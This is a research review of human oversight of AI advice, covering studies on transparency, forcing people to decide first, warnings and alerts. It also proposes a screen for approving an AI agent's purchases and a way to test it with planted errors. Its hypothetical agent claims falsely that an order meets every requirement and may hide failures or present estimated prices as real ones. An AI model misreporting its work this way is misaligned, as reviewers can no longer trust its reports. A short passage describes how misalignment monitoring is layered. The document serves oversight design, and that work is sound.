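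A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and an agent from a different model family audited samples of the work. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them (p = 0.002).

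The researchers call this comparison exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. It also mixes accuracy with measures such as speed and creative quality. If an AI is better than the people it helps, an explanation can increase their gain just by making them follow the AI more often, including when it is wrong. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone.

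### Operators of simulated uncrewed vehicles

The strongest evidence against the idea that transparency is generally harmful comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. In this field, transparency usually means showing how an automated system reached its advice and what it predicts will happen.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Each factor had a weight, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. A program recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time.

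Every student worked with two displays. One showed only how the program ranked the importance of the three factors. The other added bar charts of its calculations, including the conditions it had taken into account. A mistake appeared as a missing symbol or a wrong number, which the student could compare with the map. These are the averages for the 64 students who did not also see the program's confidence:

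| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Response bias, c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Overload does not easily explain this result. With the fuller display, people worked faster, were better at telling right advice from wrong, and found the work slightly easier. But they did not catch more mistakes, because they also became more willing to accept the advice, which roughly cancelled the benefit of their better judgment when the advice was wrong. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that if their judgment had not improved, people who accepted 91% of right advice would have rejected only about 61% of wrong advice.

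The other 67 students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. This had no overall effect on accuracy. They rejected 64% of wrong advice labeled highly confident and 74% of wrong advice labeled somewhat confident, so the label changed how readily they rejected advice without clearly improving their judgment.

Other experiments with vehicles found better error detection. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues covers 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. In six, people responded to an automated system's proposals, and several of these reported that transparency helped people accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload. However, 12 used participants who were not experts in the work, and some had as few as ten people.

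One exception is an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which transparency lowered both sensitivity and the rejection of wrong advice. Meta-analyses also disagree. One by Sargent and colleagues, which Pharmer and colleagues summarise, found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium one for speed, and more dependence on automation. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

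Several features of the vehicle task may explain why people did better than in many of the other cases. Tatasciore's students watched a 20-minute lesson, practised 20 missions without advice and learned after every mission whether they and the program had been right. In the apartment task, people got no feedback during the test and saw the badly wrong prices at the end.

The screen also showed the information needed to check the program's advice. There were only two vehicles, and the bar charts set out a calculation that students would otherwise have had to do themselves. This made checking easier, much as the drawn routes did in the mazes. A heatmap of an X-ray or an argument about a physics problem is harder for an overseer to compare with the facts.

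People may still decide not to check. In another experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants knew beforehand how reliable the automation was. As the cost-benefit account predicts, greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but did not stop them from accepting it when reliability was high.

The recommendation may also discourage checking. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the extra information from the recommendation in a similar task with 142 students. With recommendations, students chose vehicles faster and more accurately but were worse at telling whether the system's information was accurate. However, the extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, so removing the recommendation might also remove that benefit.

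### The 2026 theory of a "transparency paradox"

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose that explanations can make people question their own reasoning, which uses up working memory. In their theory, if the load becomes too great, people feel less in control and eventually stop using the AI.

Their model treats the sense of control, A, as a quantity that drifts up or down while also varying at random. Its average rate of growth depends on the amount of information, I:

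μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05I − 0.01I².

With these settings, the sense of control tends to grow when I is below about 1.5 and shrink when I is above that. At I = 4 the rate is −0.26, and the model predicts that an average person will disengage after about 25 minutes. People with more working memory stay engaged longer. The best policy is to give information while the person feels in control and withhold it when she is tired or overloaded.

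The evidence for this is a simulation. Margondai and Mouloua ran the model thousands of times and the results matched their equations, which shows that the calculations agree but not that people behave this way. They also assumed that decision quality rises and then falls as information increases, so the simulation can't be evidence for that pattern. An experiment with people is under way.

Human data give the theory limited support. Margondai and Mouloua cite a study in which physicians' performance was 55% with explanations of a whole model and 81% to 87% with explanations of single cases. The difference could be due to the kind of explanation rather than the amount. In Tatasciore's experiment, more information lowered workload.

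The theory is also about a different failure from the one in most of the harmful cases. In the theory, overloaded users disengage, and one sign of this is that they accept fewer of the AI's recommendations. But people who read an AI's reasoning beside its verdict on a chatbot's sentence accepted more of its verdicts, including the wrong ones.

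## Designing what an overseer sees

A written argument can persuade an overseer before she has looked at the case herself. One remedy is to hold back the AI's answer until she has had a chance to think. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that interrupts quick acceptance.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrate.

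The analysis covers 199 people from Mechanical Turk, most of whom tried two designs. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs did one of the following:

- asked people to choose for themselves, then showed the suggestion and let them change their answer;
- made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- showed the suggestion only to people who clicked a button.

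| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people catch many more of the AI's mistakes, but on the meals the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The published averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

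People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult. On average, people liked both kinds about equally, but those who enjoy demanding mental work liked the forcing designs less (3.44 compared with 3.75), even though they benefited at least as much. A design that delays each approval by 30 seconds would also keep a reviewer with 200 approvals a day waiting for 100 minutes.

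Designs that force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In the COVID-19 experiment, deciding before seeing the advice didn't protect people from a misleading adviser either.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer right ones

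*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on what designers could add when people already answer before seeing a model's advice. In it, 400 people answered law-school questions and estimated the number of objects in photographs, such as jellybeans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

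The researchers compared ordinary advice with three alternatives. One added a reminder to verify the information, and another highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the argument or calculation.

These results cover cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the estimates, any movement towards the AI's number counts as following it. The d′ figures are calculated from the published rates:

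| Task and advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law questions, ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Law questions, reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Law questions, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Law questions, no final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |
| Estimates, ordinary advice | 91% | 85% | 0.30 |
| Estimates, no final answer | 67% | 57% | 0.26 |

Leaving out the final answer in the estimation task cut over-reliance sharply (p = 0.004) but also made people ignore much more of the good advice (p < 0.001). Their sensitivity hardly changed. They seem to have used the advice less because it took more work, not because they got better at judging it.

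On the law questions, the reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed (p = 0.04). It did not significantly improve that ratio on the estimates. Each person saw only two questions of each kind, and Bo and colleagues point out that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on AI advisers, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

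### Questions about an agent's plan

A more demanding option is to make the overseer answer a question about the AI's work before approving it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps.

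One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest planted errors. They overlooked significantly fewer than people who answered the what-if question (p = 0.008 after correction), but not significantly fewer than people who answered no question. Asking both questions did not clearly help either. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although the people who answered it overlooked the most errors.

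The paper's statistical model complicates the result. In the model, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of an accurate judgment compared with people who answered no question (p = 0.002). But tasks with planted errors also appear easier than clean ones in the model, the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, people who looked for assumptions did better than people who answered no question. The published results therefore don't establish whether looking for assumptions helps or hurts accuracy.

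### Descriptions of where a model fails

A general warning doesn't tell an overseer which outputs to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested telling people how well the AI did on particular kinds of case. It reports three experiments, the two on hotel reviews and birds that Vaccaro and colleagues included in their meta-analysis and a third on satellite images.

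Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but only 40% of one set of five harder items and 20% of another. One group of people saw a note on each hard item, such as a statement that the AI confused two kinds of woodpecker 80% of the time. Other groups saw the AI's answers without notes or worked without AI. Each group had about 25 people per task.

People with the notes were more accurate than people without AI on reviews (p < 0.001) and birds (p = 0.048), but not on satellite images. They did not significantly beat people who saw the AI's answers without notes on any task overall. The clearest benefit was on the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the notes removed that harm.

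On the reviews, the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on the items they described. Few people can recognise a fake review, so knowing the AI was probably wrong may not have helped participants judge for themselves. They could still have scored about 80% on the worst group by reversing the AI's answer each time. Blanchard and colleagues say the notes improved error verification in all three tasks, which overstates these results.

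Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such notes be short, tell people when and how to override the AI, and cover only failures that are common or serious. They based this advice on earlier research and did not test it by varying the notes. The message about odd apartments also fit this advice, since it pointed to a specific feature that the model handled badly.

### Detail on request

Designers could also show little information at first and let people open more. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied this idea with a program that rated how positive a piece of writing was. One version showed only the overall rating on a meter, and another also coloured each word by its effect on the rating.

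Before using the program, the 74 participants expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After trying both, they split evenly over which they preferred. Thirteen people called the colours distracting, though a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the two versions.

In a second study, with 12 students, half saw the coloured words only after they finished writing and clicked a button to ask how the program had calculated the rating. Springer and Whittaker propose extending this into stages. The first click would open a one-sentence explanation, the next would show the most influential words, and later clicks would show the rest.

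Neither study measured whether people caught more mistakes, so this remains a proposal. The studies also found that hiding detail can mislead people. About a quarter of the people who preferred the plain meter thought it took the whole context into account, but both versions added up the same scores for individual words. The plain meter hid the program's mistakes on particular words, which made the program look more capable.

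### A screen for approving purchases

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to order 12 docking stations that fit the office laptops, arrive by Friday and cost no more than $2,400 in total. The agent fills a cart and writes that the order meets every requirement. But the shop's checkout page gives Monday as the delivery date. A reviewer has to approve the order before the agent can pay.

The reviewer first sees the employee's request in its original words, beside details that software has copied from the checkout page: 12 docks at $189 each, $2,328 with delivery, arriving Monday. A quoted line from the manufacturer's website lists the laptops that the docks fit. The agent's summary appears later, so the reviewer can compare "Friday" in the request with "Monday" on the checkout page before she reads the agent's claim that everything is in order.

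The overseer chooses to approve, reject or investigate before she sees the agent's summary and the verdict of any automated checker. She can then change her answer, and the system saves both versions. For a routine reorder of printer paper, the company might skip this step to save time.

Each requirement links to the screenshot and log entry that support it. From there the overseer can open the complete log and the agent's reasoning trace. Most people in the experiment with the imaginary AI Theta never opened a link, so anything she needs for every decision belongs in the first view.

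**What triggers an alert.** Software can compare dates, quantities and totals without a person's help. If an order clearly breaks a limit, the system should return it to the agent before the reviewer sees it. This check would catch the Monday delivery if the software read both dates correctly. Alerts are for facts that need the reviewer's judgment, such as a first payment to an unfamiliar seller, a recurring charge, or a price the agent estimated because it could not find one. Each alert should state the fact and link to its source.

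The evidence for these choices varies:

| Choice | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show source evidence before the agent's argument | Partly tested | Quoted evidence without a verdict helped newer fact-checkers, but not clearly more practised ones |
| Ask for a decision before showing the verdict | Tested | Fewer mistakes accepted in the meal task, with no gain in overall accuracy |
| Link requirements to the log | Tested | Reviewers of a web agent worked faster but caught no more mistakes |
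| Keep the full log behind a click | Proposed | Springer and Whittaker did not measure error detection |
| Give specific alerts | Partly tested | Helped with odd apartments and woodpeckers, but not with fake reviews |
| Add a general warning | Tested | Mixed results |
| Skip the first decision for routine orders | Proposed | No direct test |

Nobody has tested this combination, and the experiment with two questions about a plan is a reason not to assume that the benefits of several useful features will add up. To keep reviewers attentive, Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating them, training them to recognise fatigue and making them slow down at important points in an agent's work. Companies would have to test whether these measures help their own reviewers.

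### Testing the screen with planted errors

A company can test its screen by giving reviewers finished orders, some with planted errors. Each order should have a clean version and a faulty one, with different reviewers seeing each. Otherwise, one screen may do better because its errors were easier to find. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, gave each writing task its own kind of error, so they could not compare how easily people found the different kinds.

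The errors should include some that no automatic check would catch. An agent might pick a dock that fits a similar laptop, report an estimated price as a real one, or fail to look for the seller's return policy. Reviewers should also explain each rejection. Ghosh and colleagues compared participants' written comments with the planted errors, so that objecting to the wrong thing did not count as catching the error.

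The company should then report how often reviewers accept right and wrong orders, as separate figures. Here is an invented result for two screens, with 400 right orders and 400 wrong ones reviewed on each:

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right orders accepted | 360 (90%) | 352 (88%) |
| Wrong orders accepted | 160 (40%) | 120 (30%) |

Half of these orders are wrong, which is useful for measurement but unlike real purchasing. Suppose that only 200 of the next 10,000 real orders are wrong. If reviewers' error rates hold, they will approve 60 wrong orders with the new screen instead of 80, but reject 1,176 right orders instead of 980. The company avoids 20 bad purchases but gets 196 more needless rejections, so the new screen is worthwhile only if a bad purchase costs at least about ten times as much as a needless rejection. Overall accuracy, which counts both errors equally,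 would fall from 89.4% to 87.6%.

A test needs about 350 wrong orders per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the catch rate from 40% to 30%. It needs more if some reviewers are much better than others, because judgments by the same person are not independent.

Reviewers may also look harder when they know half of the orders are wrong. The company can check this by occasionally planting an error in the normal queue, with a safeguard that stops the order from going through. Planted errors only cover problems the testers have thought of, so the company should add real mistakes it discovers later to the next round of tests.

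The test should record what reviewers do as well as what they decide. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and found that most studies measured only reliance. If reviewers never open the compatibility list, the company should make it easier to see. If they open it and still approve the wrong dock, they may need help interpreting it.

### What to keep and what to display

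A reasoning trace taken off the first screen should still be kept, because an investigator may need the full log to find out why an agent paid the wrong seller, whether it hid a failure and whether it has done the same thing before. The researchers in the apartment study, for example, used their model's weights to find its fault.

The experiments compare what people see while judging an output, so they don't justify withholding a model's workings from reviewers, auditors or the people its decisions affect. A company should keep the complete record and let reviewers open any of it, even if the first screen shows only a few lines. It should also save a copy of what that screen showed, since an investigator will want to know what the reviewer could have noticed.

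AI laboratories face a similar choice when they monitor their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers (probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation) and a human response. Where software decides which cases reach people, a test should plant errors before the first filter as well as in the human reviewers' queue. Otherwise, as with confidence-based routing, the test will miss errors that the software filters out before anyone sees them.

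### What Article 14 asks

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to monitor it for anomalies and interpret its outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs. As Mitchell and colleagues note, the Act also expects them to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. An agent that buys office equipment would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would.

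These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not prescribe a particular display or set a minimum rate of error detection. Mitchell and colleagues criticize rules of this kind for barely addressing whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision. A company could get direct evidence about its own overseers by planting errors and measuring how many they catch.
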